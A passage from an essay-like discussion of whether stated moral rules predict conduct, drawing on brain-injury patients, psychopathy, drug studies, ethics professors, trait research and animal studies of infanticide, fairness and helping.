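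Damasio's explanation is that feelings acquired through experience normally steer people away from bad options before they have thought them through. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game in which some packs pay well at first but lose money in the long run. After several turns, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad pack, and they come to prefer the good ones. Patients with injuries like E.V.R.'s do not sweat in anticipation and keep choosing the bad packs.

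Another explanation of why E.V.R. did well in the laboratory relies less on emotion. In the tests, he was given each problem in words, was told that it was a problem, and had time to think. At work and at home, he had to notice for himself that a partner was untrustworthy or that his wife was unhappy. This fits Ryle's view that knowing principles is not enough for knowing how to apply them.

E.V.R. had learned his principles over decades before his injury. Neurologists at the University of Iowa later examined two young adults who had suffered similar injuries as babies. A vehicle had run over one of them at fifteen months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with educated parents and well-adjusted siblings. By the age of fourteen, the first needed residential treatment. She stole from her family and from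 shops, lied constantly, and later neglected her baby's needs. The second ran up large debts, stole, sometimes assaulted people, and did not support his child, and neither of them showed any guilt.

Their intelligence was normal, like E.V.R.'s, but they did badly on the moral dilemmas, mostly considering how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 patients injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack people. It seems that people need to respond emotionally to praise and punishment to learn moral rules, but can still state the rules and follow many of them if they later lose that response.

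That is a lot to infer from two people, especially since one had damage on both sides of the brain and the other only on the right. Both also failed a planning puzzle, and one failed a test of learning from feedback. Neither task involves morals, so their trouble with moral rules may have been part of a wider trouble with learning from results. A person who had the same injury in infancy and grew up honest might never have seen a neurologist.

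A later study gives the comparison some support. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that patients injured early in life were readier than those injured as adults to approve of self-serving acts that harmed others or broke moral rules. The region in the title is the lower middle part of the front of the brain, roughly the area damaged in E.V.R.

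### An injury that changes verdicts

If E.V.R. could reason normally about moral dilemmas, we might expect patients like him to give normal verdicts too. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found that they usually do, with one exception. They tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, twelve patients with damage to parts of the brain that matter less for emotion, and twelve healthy people. All six in the first group had weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, such as mutilation. A clinician who did not know the purpose of the study rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as less badly affected.

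Each participant read 50 scenarios and answered yes or no to a question like "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 scenarios without moral content, or on 11 in which someone would do harm from a distance, for example by diverting a runaway boxcar. The remaining 21 scenarios involved harming someone directly. In eight of these, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients and nearly everyone in the comparison groups said no. The other 13 set a terrible act against a large benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. The patients said yes more often in every one of these 13. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, so if a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient would have a chance of about 82 per cent.

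Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on rules they still knew, one against harming people and one for maximising total welfare. When only the first applied, they gave the usual answer. When the two conflicted, they lacked the strong feeling against the act that would have settled the matter. If this is right, the patients relied more on explicit rules than healthy people do, and we could predict their verdicts better from a list of principles than we could a healthy person's. This fits Greene's two-process account of moral judgement.

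But a general lack of emotion cannot be the full explanation. In another experiment, patients with this kind of injury played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which cost them money. Koenigs and colleagues explain this by saying that the patients feel little for others but control their own anger badly. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that reduced emotion alone is not a satisfactory explanation, and points out that the patients played the game for real money but only imagined what they would do in the other experiment. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that such patients also judge failed attempts to harm people, and accidental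 harms, mostly by their outcomes. It relates both findings to a difficulty in considering anything beyond the immediate situation, which would include a person's intentions.

One patient who can state the rules perfectly well but cannot run his life is enough to show that a person can lose one ability and keep the other, provided he was normal before the injury and the tests were sound. We need many more than six patients to estimate how common or how large the effect is. The same six people answered all 13 difficult scenarios, so the scenarios are not independent tests. If one patient changed his answer from no to yes throughout, the share of the group answering yes would rise by 17 percentage points on every scenario. Koenigs and colleagues also chose patients with both the brain damage and the emotional deficits, so they could not tell whether another effect of the damage had changed the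 verdicts. *Comparing and Contrasting* reports that several other teams have since found the same pattern, which is reassuring, although their samples were usually small as well.

### Offenders who know the rules

Psychopaths feel little guilt or empathy, manipulate others and often act impulsively. A popular view is that they know moral rules but are not moved by them. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested this view in the Netherlands with 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. The offenders all came from a forensic psychiatric centre, and a clinician had scored them on a standard checklist of psychopathic traits. In a stress test, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

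The men answered 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used. All three groups were less willing to harm someone directly than from a distance, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. In case the psychopaths were lying about the dilemmas, Cima and colleagues also gave the men a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and again found no significant difference. They concluded that people do not need normal social emotions to tell right from wrong in such cases, but may need them to care about the difference.

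The sample was too small to show that the groups were alike. With 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. There were some signs of a difference. On 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which the harm would help other people, the psychopaths had the highest rate of approval, and on 4 of them the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

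The claim that psychopaths "don't care" has even less direct support, because nobody measured how much the men cared about their verdicts. Cima and colleagues inferred it from the men's crimes and flat emotions. But the other offenders had committed similar crimes, including murder (35 per cent, against 29 per cent of the psychopaths) and sexual offences (48 per cent against 36), and their cortisol rose normally under stress. People can therefore commit such crimes without a blunted stress response, and that response alone cannot explain the psychopaths' crimes.

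Earlier evidence had suggested that psychopaths do not know the rules in the ordinary way. The psychologist James Blair found that adult psychopaths tended to treat breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. They might say, for example, that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is as wrong as hitting the waiter. But an offender who wants to look reformed has a reason to call every breach a serious wrong. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) made this tactic useless by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half were only breaches of convention, so the prisoners had to sort them. Those with higher psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest.

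*Psychopaths and blame* argues that the instruction also made the task easier. An intelligent man could work out which acts other people call moral wrongs, even if he saw no difference himself, and in this experiment intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in performance. Scores on the shallow-emotion part of the checklist predicted worse performance, but total scores did not. The prisoners may therefore have had two ways to reach the right answer, and those who lacked the emotional one had to rely on knowing how other people talk.

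In a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies, Julia Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits did give somewhat different moral judgements, but the relation was weak, with a correlation of about 0.16 for decisions about dilemmas. That corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. An experiment as small as the Dutch one would detect a difference of that size only about one time in six, so its result does not conflict with theirs.

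A small average difference may hide larger ones in particular cases. Psychopaths who feel little anxiety were more willing than non-psychopaths to harm someone directly for the sake of others, but anxious psychopaths were not. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. It reports that people with strong psychopathic traits were more accepting than others of frightening someone, but not of physically injuring someone. This may be because people hear "do not hit people" thousands of times but have to rely on sympathy to see what is wrong with a cruel threat.

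The wording of the question also matters. Koenigs and Cima both asked "Would you do it?", which people can answer differently from "Is it right?" The title of *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* states such a difference. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others in their own standards and, to some extent, in their understanding of society's.

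"They know the rules and don't care" is therefore a fair summary of how most psychopathic offenders deal with obvious wrongs such as theft, but it exaggerates how normal their judgement is in other cases. Knowing and caring may also be less separate than the summary implies. A person who has never been upset by someone else's fear might learn that frightening people is wrong only from other people, as a colour-blind person learns that grass is green.

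### A drug that changes verdicts

Injured patients and offenders differ from other people in many ways besides their emotions. In 2010, Molly Crockett and her colleagues avoided this problem by giving healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin in the brain. On other days, the same volunteers took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across treatments. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and both effects were stronger in people who scored high on a test of empathy.

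The drug changed the volunteers' verdicts without anyone giving them a new rule or argument, so nobody could have predicted the change from the principles they held. But the drug may not have changed their concern for others. Serotonin helps people hold back from unpleasant things of any kind, and *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that rats became insensitive to punishment when researchers lowered their serotonin. In dilemmas like those Koenigs used, "yes" always means doing something and "no" means leaving things alone, so a drug that made people reluctant to do *anything* unpleasant would look like one that had made them stricter about harm.

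Some critics worried that such a drug would stop people acting bravely, citing Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on an aeroplane while other passengers stayed in their seats. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION* replies that the experiment concerned imaginary harm to innocent people, in cases that often have no agreed answer. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to stop a terrorist, and the other passengers stayed seated because they were afraid.

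Later work used choices with real consequences. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, built on their earlier finding that most people are more averse to causing pain to others than to themselves. Volunteers chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of electric shocks, for themselves or for a stranger. Citalopram made them ask for more money before they would allow shocks, whoever would receive them. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced the extra concern for the stranger. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes the first result as greater aversion to harm and the second as less altruism. The first result fits the idea that serotonin makes people hold back from harm in general, because a drug that acted only on moral concern should not have made them more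 reluctant to accept shocks themselves.

### Professors, mice and meat

Professors of ethics study moral principles for a living, so if principles strongly influence conduct, we might expect to see that influence in how these professors behave. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared American professors of ethics with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked the professors for their opinions on matters such as eating meat, giving to charity, voting and replying to students, and what they did in practice. They could check some of the answers, for example by sending emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

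The largest difference in opinion concerned meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other subjects. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from the 45 per cent of professors in other subjects who said they had. On most other measures, too, the ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues.

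Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. If so, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may conclude that everyone, including herself, is a little worse than she had thought, and keep eating it. Such a disposition would weaken the effect of any principle her colleagues do not follow. The figures do not show that principles have no effect, since they compare whole groups, and an individual ethicist may have given up meat because of an argument.

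People's answers about imaginary cases are not always a good guide to what they do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) showed students in Belgium two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five mice a very painful shock, and the student could press a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was not real, but the students did not know this. Other participants, who only read a description and said what they would do, were about twice as likely to leave the button alone as those who faced the real cages.

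Bostyn and colleagues had also given the participants ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. The answers did not predict who would press the button, though they were related to how people felt about the decision, such as how much they doubted it. We should not conclude too much from this about how people would treat human victims. Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge may think that people have a right not to be sacrificed and that mice do not. She could press the button without contradicting her principles, and a psychologist who expected her to refuse would have misunderstood them. The result counts more clearly against using trolley answers to measure a general readiness to do harm for a greater good.

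There is also good evidence that moral arguments can change conduct. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

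The researchers then looked at campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure was 45 per cent in the meat group and still 52 per cent in the charity group. The teaching therefore changed what students bought, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on their own reports. The change was small, as the figures for the professors would suggest, and most meals that had included meat before the class still did.

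It is unclear whether the students were following a new principle. They might have bought less meat because an argument convinced them, because the video disgusted them, or because they noticed that their classmates disapproved. In a follow-up, all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, but only half also watched film from factory farms. Both halves changed their opinions by about the same amount, which suggests that reading and discussion were enough. The effect on purchases may have been larger among those who saw the film, but the researchers could not be sure.

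### Whether dispositions predict better

If stated principles predict conduct poorly, we might try to predict it from dispositions such as honesty and kindness. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they believed nobody would know. In one test, the children marked their own papers, which the researchers had secretly copied. In another, they could take coins from a box used for a puzzle. A child who cheated in one test often did not cheat in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, and Hartshorne and May concluded that children do not have a general trait of honesty.

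The usual reply is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone's character, just as a single question is a poor measure of how much history she knows. If two single tests have a correlation *r*, we can estimate the correlation between the averages of two sets of *k* such tests with a formula that psychologists call Spearman–Brown:

R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The second column below gives the result when *r* is 0.23. The last column gives the correlation between an average of *k* tests and one further test.

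| Tests averaged (*k*) | Correlation with another average of *k* tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

If we ranked children by honesty using ten tests, we could expect another ten tests to give a similar ranking, so even these data show something like a general trait of honesty. But however many tests we average, the correlation between that average and a single new act cannot exceed 0.48, the square root of 0.23. A teacher who knew a child's average honesty perfectly could say roughly how often he would cheat over a year, but would often be wrong about whether he would cheat on a particular afternoon.

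William Fleeson found the same contrast in daily life. In studies he published in 2001, people reported several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. Nearly everyone showed nearly every level of each trait, so someone who was usually quiet was talkative at times. Yet each person's average was very similar from one week to another. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best described as a distribution of behaviour, with an average and a spread. Because he studied traits such as sociability and relied on people's own reports, his results support the general reply to Hartshorne and May better than they support any claim about honesty.

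Isabel Thielmann and colleagues (2020) combined 770 studies that related personality to how people behaved in economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger or contributing to a common fund. Across 51 traits, the average correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, so the strongest trait accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in what people did. Most of these games were played once, so the figures have the same limit as the last column of the table.

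The traits that did predict behaviour mostly suited the situation. For example, traits to do with fairness or greed should matter most in games where a player can exploit someone who cannot retaliate. Thielmann and colleagues had expected this, because a trait can show only when the circumstances allow it. Quine made the same point about solubility. A description that includes the circumstances, such as "she is kind to people who depend on her, unless she is in a hurry", may predict a good deal more than "she is kind", but it takes longer to state and requires us to know her better.

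So neither kind of description predicts a single act by a stranger well. Comparing them is not quite fair, since researchers usually measure a principle with one or two questions and a trait with a questionnaire of many items. Both predict better when they are more specific. Schwitzgebel's students changed what they bought after a class about meat, and it would be surprising if a class about being a good person had done the same.

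### The tendency to follow rules

People differ in how they respond to rules. *Why people follow rules* (2025), by Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo, measures these responses in online experiments with a total of 14,034 participants. In the main task, a participant moved a marker across a screen towards a finish, past a red traffic light. The rule, given in the instructions, was to wait for green. Each second of waiting reduced the participant's payment. Participants were anonymous, and going through the red light carried no punishment and did not harm anyone else.

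Across versions of this basic experiment, between 55 and 70 per cent of participants followed the rule. They had no material reason to wait, and breaking the rule would not have hurt anyone, so fear and sympathy can hardly explain their compliance. Gächter and colleagues attribute it partly to respect for rules as such, and partly to what participants believed others would do and think proper. More people complied when the researchers added incentives to obey or made a violation harm somebody else.

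Quine would have accepted this as guidance by a rule, because the participants knew the rule, could have stated it, and would have had no reason to stop the marker without it. This is much harder to show for "return what is not yours", since someone who returns a wallet may be thinking of the owner and not of any rule.

Yet everyone in the experiment had read the same rule, and between 30 and 45 per cent broke it. To predict who would wait, we would need to know how strongly each participant was inclined to follow rules and how much she cared about what others expected. The inclination to follow rules is a disposition, but it predicts no particular action until someone supplies a rule. A woman who always obeys traffic lights will stop at a red one, but will walk straight past the same spot if the light has been removed. The inclination may also be limited to rules that are easy to follow,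 so someone who waits a few seconds for a light on a screen may still keep a lost wallet with $94 in it.

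## Animals: conduct that fits a rule and the mechanism behind it

Male house mice often kill newborn pups, but they usually stop by about the time their own litter would be born. Their conduct fits the rule "do not kill your own young". The case is simpler than most human ones because a mouse cannot state this rule, and we have no reason to think it would feel remorse for breaking it. It is also more useful than the Babyeaters for comparing a rule with the mechanism behind it, because biologists can change a mouse or its surroundings and see what it does.

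### The male mouse's rule

Perrigo, Belvin and colleagues (1993), in *Genetic Mediation of Infanticide and Parental Behavior*, describe how males of a laboratory stock called CF-1 usually treat pups. About half of the males that have never mated attack a newborn pup. Immediately after mating, 90 per cent do. Three weeks later, hardly any attack, and most groom the pup, carry it to the nest and keep it warm. Between 50 and 60 days after mating, when their own young would no longer be suckling, many start killing pups again.

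The ultimate explanation is that killing can help a male to leave more descendants. As Miyamichi (2024) explains in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, a female seldom becomes fertile while she is suckling, so a male that kills another male's litter may mate with the mother sooner. He also removes competitors of his future offspring. If he killed his own litter, he would lose more than he gained. This would explain why mating at first makes males more dangerous to pups, since a pup that a male meets the day after mating cannot come from that mating.

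The males do not learn any of this from their mothers. Perrigo and colleagues compared CF-1 mice with a stock descended from wild mice, in which 80 to 90 per cent of virgin males kill pups. When CF-1 mothers fostered newborn males of the wild stock, the males grew up even more dangerous to pups than usual, and none cared for a pup. Upbringing therefore had some effect, but the opposite of what imitation would produce. When the stocks were crossed in both directions, sons resembled their mother's stock.

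House mice do not seem to distinguish their own pups from others, even though their conduct so far seems to fit the rule "do not kill your own young". According to Perrigo and colleagues, earlier experiments had found no detectable difference in how adults treated related and unrelated pups. In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, experimenters removed the mother and her litter from the cage and gave the father three unfamiliar pups that were not his. Every father tested carried pups to the nest. Among virgin males, 39 per cent attacked the pups and 56 per cent ignored them.

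A more accurate rule would therefore be "spare every pup you meet from about three to about seven weeks after mating", regardless of whose pup it is. If a male stays near his mate, most of the pups he meets in those weeks will be his own, so both rules fit nearly everything he does. They differ when he meets a stranger's pup, which only the second rule protects.

### Longer and shorter days

The mechanism has to keep time for about three weeks. To find out how it does so, Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1992), in *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse*, kept some males on a 22-hour day and others on a 27-hour day, each divided equally between light and darkness. When the males stopped killing depended on the number of light-dark cycles they had experienced since mating, not the number of hours.

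Suppose that a particular male changes after 20 cycles. On the short schedule, he will stop killing pups 18.3 days after mating (20 × 22 ÷ 24), and on the long one, after 22.5 days (20 × 27 ÷ 24). A mouse's pregnancy lasts 18 to 20 days. If his mate lived on ordinary days while he lived on 27-hour ones, he would still be dangerous for between two and a half and four and a half days after the birth of his own pups. (The figure of 20 cycles is only an illustration. Males differ in when they change, and most of them alternate between attacking and caring for several days first.)

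In nature, every day lasts 24 hours, so counting day-night cycles and counting hours give the same answer, and both protect the male's own litter. No amount of watching wild mice would tell us which of the two their behaviour depends on. If a cause is something that changes the behaviour when it changes, the number of cycles since mating is a much better candidate than the pups' parentage.

The mice were probably not just counting sunrises. In constant darkness, with no cycles to count, the change still came within three weeks, although later than usual. In constant light, it came early. Perrigo and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on the body's daily clock, which light normally adjusts. *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior* (Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal, 1991) reports that the same males took about the same time to change when they mated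 at six months old and again at nine months, but much longer at eighteen months. Unlike the rule alone, knowledge of the clock would give someone a reason to worry about litters with elderly fathers.

The rule still helps explain the behavior. The delay is about three weeks, rather than one or ten, because pregnancy takes about three weeks, and males that changed much later would have killed their own young. "Do not kill your own young" describes what the mechanism achieved in the conditions in which it evolved, but we cannot predict from it how a male will behave when an experimenter changes those conditions.

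### Several mechanisms for one rule

The timer that starts at mating works better in some mice than in others. In *parental controls* (2014), the neuroscientist Catherine Dulac told the Harvard Gazette that half of the males her team separated from females straight after mating behaved like fathers three weeks later. That is a striking share for males that had no contact with a pregnant female, but it is well short of the nearly complete change in CF-1 males.

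In some other house mice, mating alone does very little to stop males from killing pups. *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which males also had to live near the pregnant female. Sharing a cage divided by wire mesh was enough, so the signal is probably a scent. Males that lived across the mesh from a pregnant female but had not mated kept killing pups. Mating seems to prepare these males to respond to a scent that doesn't identify the father.

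Whether a male Mongolian gerbil spares pups also depends on the female's presence, at least before he has reared a litter. More than 60 per cent of inexperienced males tried to eat a strange pup when they were living with a female that was not pregnant. The figure fell to about 10 per cent in the middle of their mate's pregnancy and to zero in its last week. If experimenters took the pregnant female away, the males still spared pups a minute later, but half of them attacked after one to three days. Males that had already reared a litter did not attack even after three days without her.

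The rule "do not kill your own young" fits CF-1 mice, other house mice and gerbils, much as Putnam's explanation of the square peg covers pegs of steel or bone. A description of the CF-1 timer covers only some of these animals, so the rule is the simpler description for comparing species. But the rule could badly mislead someone about to remove a pregnant gerbil from a cage, because new and experienced fathers fit it equally well only while she is there.

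### Circuits for attack and care

Neuroscientists have traced both kinds of behaviour to small groups of cells deep in the brain. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) describes cells that become active when mice of either sex care for pups. These cells produce galanin, a chemical messenger, and lie in the medial preoptic area, which also has a role in sex, sleep and body temperature. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (Autry, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a different group nearby, which produces the messenger urocortin-3. In males, these cells became active during attacks on pups, but not during fights with other males or while hunting.

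Cells can be active during a behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also destroyed some cells and made others sensitive to light, which let them switch those cells on or off. Tsuneoka, Tokita and colleagues used a toxin to destroy two neighbouring areas (*Distinct preoptic-BST nuclei dissociate paternal and infanticidal behavior in mice*, 2015). The table gives the main results from the three groups of experiments.

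| What the researchers changed | In which mice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the organ in the nose that detects scent signals | Virgin males | They stopped attacking pups and cared for them |
| Destroyed galanin cells | Both sexes | Care became much worse |
| Switched on galanin cells | Virgin males | Attacks on pups fell |
| Destroyed the central part of the preoptic area | Fathers | Most of them attacked pups |
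| Destroyed the rhomboid nucleus, a nearby area | Virgin males | Attacks stopped or came later, with no clear gain in care |
| Switched off urocortin-3 cells | Virgin males | Attacks on pups fell, but care did not increase |
| Switched on urocortin-3 cells | Virgin females | They collected fewer pups and took longer to do so |

When Autry and colleagues switched off the urocortin-3 cells in virgin male mice, the males attacked fewer pups but did not start to look after them. They investigated pups as much as before and fought adult intruders as fiercely. Their conduct came closer to the rule "do not kill pups", but a newborn left with them would still have died of cold. A father that spares a pup and warms it has therefore undergone at least two changes, and the rule "do not kill your own young" describes only one of them.

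Tsuneoka and colleagues also showed that a male mouse's brain can reveal a tendency that his conduct does not. They put pups inside wire mesh balls and gave them to 14 males that had attacked pups before. The males could not hurt the pups, so an observer who recorded only injuries would have put them in the same class as good fathers. But their rhomboid nucleus became about as active as it did in males that could bite. From the activity of two brain areas, the researchers could tell whether a mouse had been hostile to pups, parental or alone in 65 of 67 cases. They appear to have chosen the cut-off points from the same animals, so the method would probably be less accurate with new ones.

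Cell types identified by a chemical they produce do not divide neatly into one for killing and another for caring. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, warns that a chemical such as galanin is an imperfect label, because some cells that take part in parenting do not produce it and some cells that produce it do other things. In an experiment he cites, switching on one type of cell with light in the medial amygdala, another region involved in social behaviour, could make males either care for pups or attack them, depending on the strength of the light. This is probably because the label covers several groups of cells with different functions. Describing the mice by this cell type would be a lower-level description than calling them hostile or parental, but it would not be enough to predict which they would be.

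No one has found the whole mechanism. *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice* describes the cause of the delayed change after mating as a fundamental gap in understanding. Neuroscientists can now make a father kill pups by destroying a small part of his brain, but they can't explain how his brain keeps track of the three weeks after mating. The number of days since an untreated CF-1 male mated still predicts when he will become safe around pups better than anything known about his galanin cells.

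### Crowding and a gene for fur colour

African striped mice are unusual among mammals because many males look after pups, including other males' pups. Others ignore pups or kill them. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) traces part of this variation to how the males lived after weaning. Those that lived alone were more likely to care for pups, and those in crowded groups were more likely to kill them.

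The researchers had expected the solitary males to be the aggressive ones, because growing up alone is stressful for most mice. They were also surprised to find that group-living males had higher activity in the preoptic area of a gene called Agouti, which biologists knew mainly for its effect on fur colour. Ricardo Mallarino, who had studied the gene in skin, says in The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* that he suspected his colleagues had analysed skin cells by mistake.

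A difference between solitary and crowded males could have many causes, so the team used a virus to raise Agouti activity in the brains of males that had tolerated pups. These males then cared less for pups, and some attacked them. Changing how hungry the mice were made no difference, although a closely related protein makes female mice eat more and mother less when food is scarce. The team also moved aggressive males out of their groups. After 16 days alone, they had lower Agouti activity and were more tolerant of pups. This is weaker evidence about the gene than the virus experiment, because moving a mouse to its own cage also changes many other things.

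The results show that crowding raises Agouti activity in the preoptic area, which makes males more hostile. We can explain a male's hostility by the crowding or by his high Agouti activity, since changing either one changes how hostile he is. A zookeeper can use the first explanation to reduce hostility by housing males less densely, while the second predicts that a solitary male will turn hostile if a virus raises his Agouti activity.

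The Transmitter's claim that these differences "come down to a single gene" goes too far. The same article quotes scientists who say that Agouti may work with oxytocin or other messengers, and that nobody yet knows which features of group life raise its activity. Neville Pillay, who studies animal behaviour, adds that striped mice living in groups in the wild help look after each other's young. Laboratory crowding must therefore differ in some important way from group life in the field, and "crowded males are hostile" may be true only in cages.

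### Do monkeys object to unequal pay?

Few people would mistakenly think a mouse has the rule in mind, but the mistake is easier to make with monkeys. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment with female capuchins in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*. A monkey gave the experimenter a token in exchange for a piece of cucumber. The monkey nearly always completed the exchange when a neighbour received cucumber for the same task, but much more often kept the token or refused the cucumber when the neighbour received a grape, which capuchins prefer. It refused even more often when the neighbour received the grape without doing anything.

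This conduct fits "equal pay for equal work", at least when the monkey gets less than its neighbour. But the monkey would also refuse cucumber if seeing a grape made it expect one and the cucumber was a disappointment. Brosnan and de Waal tried to rule this out by placing grapes in an empty cage next door. Monkeys often refused the cucumber then too, but these refusals became rarer during the session, while refusals with a neighbour present did not. This small difference is weak evidence for a sense of fairness.

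Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested another explanation on chimpanzees in 2017. They varied whether a person or a machine handed out the food, and whether another chimpanzee was there. The chimpanzees refused poor food more often when it came from a person, but the presence of a companion made no detectable difference. It should have made a difference if they were objecting to unequal treatment. They seem instead to have been disappointed in a human who could have given them something better.

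In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues collected the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 18 species and about 60,000 observations. Their meta-analysis, *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, found no sign that animals refuse food because another animal is getting a better deal. An average over so many species could hide a real effect in one of them, and refusing food is only one way to object to unfairness. But the original experiment was small, and it is no longer enough to support the conclusion many people drew from it.

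"Equal pay for equal work" is misleading here in a different way from "do not kill your own young". The mouse's rule summarises what it does under natural conditions, and misleads only if we take it for the mechanism. The capuchin's rule includes a comparison with a neighbour's reward, but there is little evidence that this comparison affected the refusals. Researchers can check this simply by removing the neighbour, and they should do so before discussing whether monkeys have a concept of fairness.

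### Rodents that free or revive their companions

In *Empathy and pro-social behavior in rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut inside a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could push the tube's door open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door regularly, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy. The rats also opened a tube that released the cagemate into a separate compartment. When a second tube held chocolate chips, they usually opened both and left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

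We could describe these rats by the rule "free a companion in distress". Alan Silberberg and colleagues proposed a simpler motive in 2014, a desire for company. Before the separate-compartment test, the rats had already learned to open the door when this brought the cagemate out to them, so they might have kept opening it from habit. When Silberberg's team started rats with the separate compartment instead, they did not learn to release the other rat, although rats readily did so when they could then be together.

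Later experiments suggest that company is not the whole explanation. In a 2020 study by Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel, rats learned to pull a chain that let another rat out of a pool of water, even when they could not meet it afterwards. A soaked rat may show more distress than a dry one in a tube, which could explain the different result. In 2016, Bartal and colleagues found that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped opening the door for a trapped rat but still opened it for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or clumsy to open a door. It seems that the other rat's distress had to upset them before they would help.

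That result supports an emotional explanation but doesn't show what the rats wanted. A rat that is upset by another's distress may want the other to feel better, or may only want to stop feeling upset itself. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving the free rat an easy way to leave. If it only wanted relief, it should leave. The same question arises about the person who finds the wallet, who can relieve her guilt by returning the wallet or by forgetting about its owner.

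In early 2025, several laboratories reported that mice tend companions that have lost consciousness. In experiments by Wenjian Sun and colleagues, a mouse that found its cagemate under anaesthetic sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. Mice pulled the tongue in more than half of the cases, which helped to open the airway. When the researchers put a small plastic ball in the unconscious animal's mouth, its companion usually removed it. Mice did more for cagemates than for strangers, and the cagemates they tended woke sooner than those left alone.

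This resembles first aid and fits the rule "revive the unconscious", but the mice may not be following that rule or have any idea of what they are doing. They also did it to dead companions, and the useful results could be a by-product. A mouse that tries more and more roughly to get a reaction from a silent, motionless companion will eventually reach the mouth, and it will stop when the other mouse moves. The motive could again be a desire for company, since an unconscious mouse offers little. Researchers could test whether the mice have a goal by arranging for some other action, such as pressing a lever, to wake the companion. A mouse that wanted to revive its companion should learn to press the lever instead of handling the tongue.

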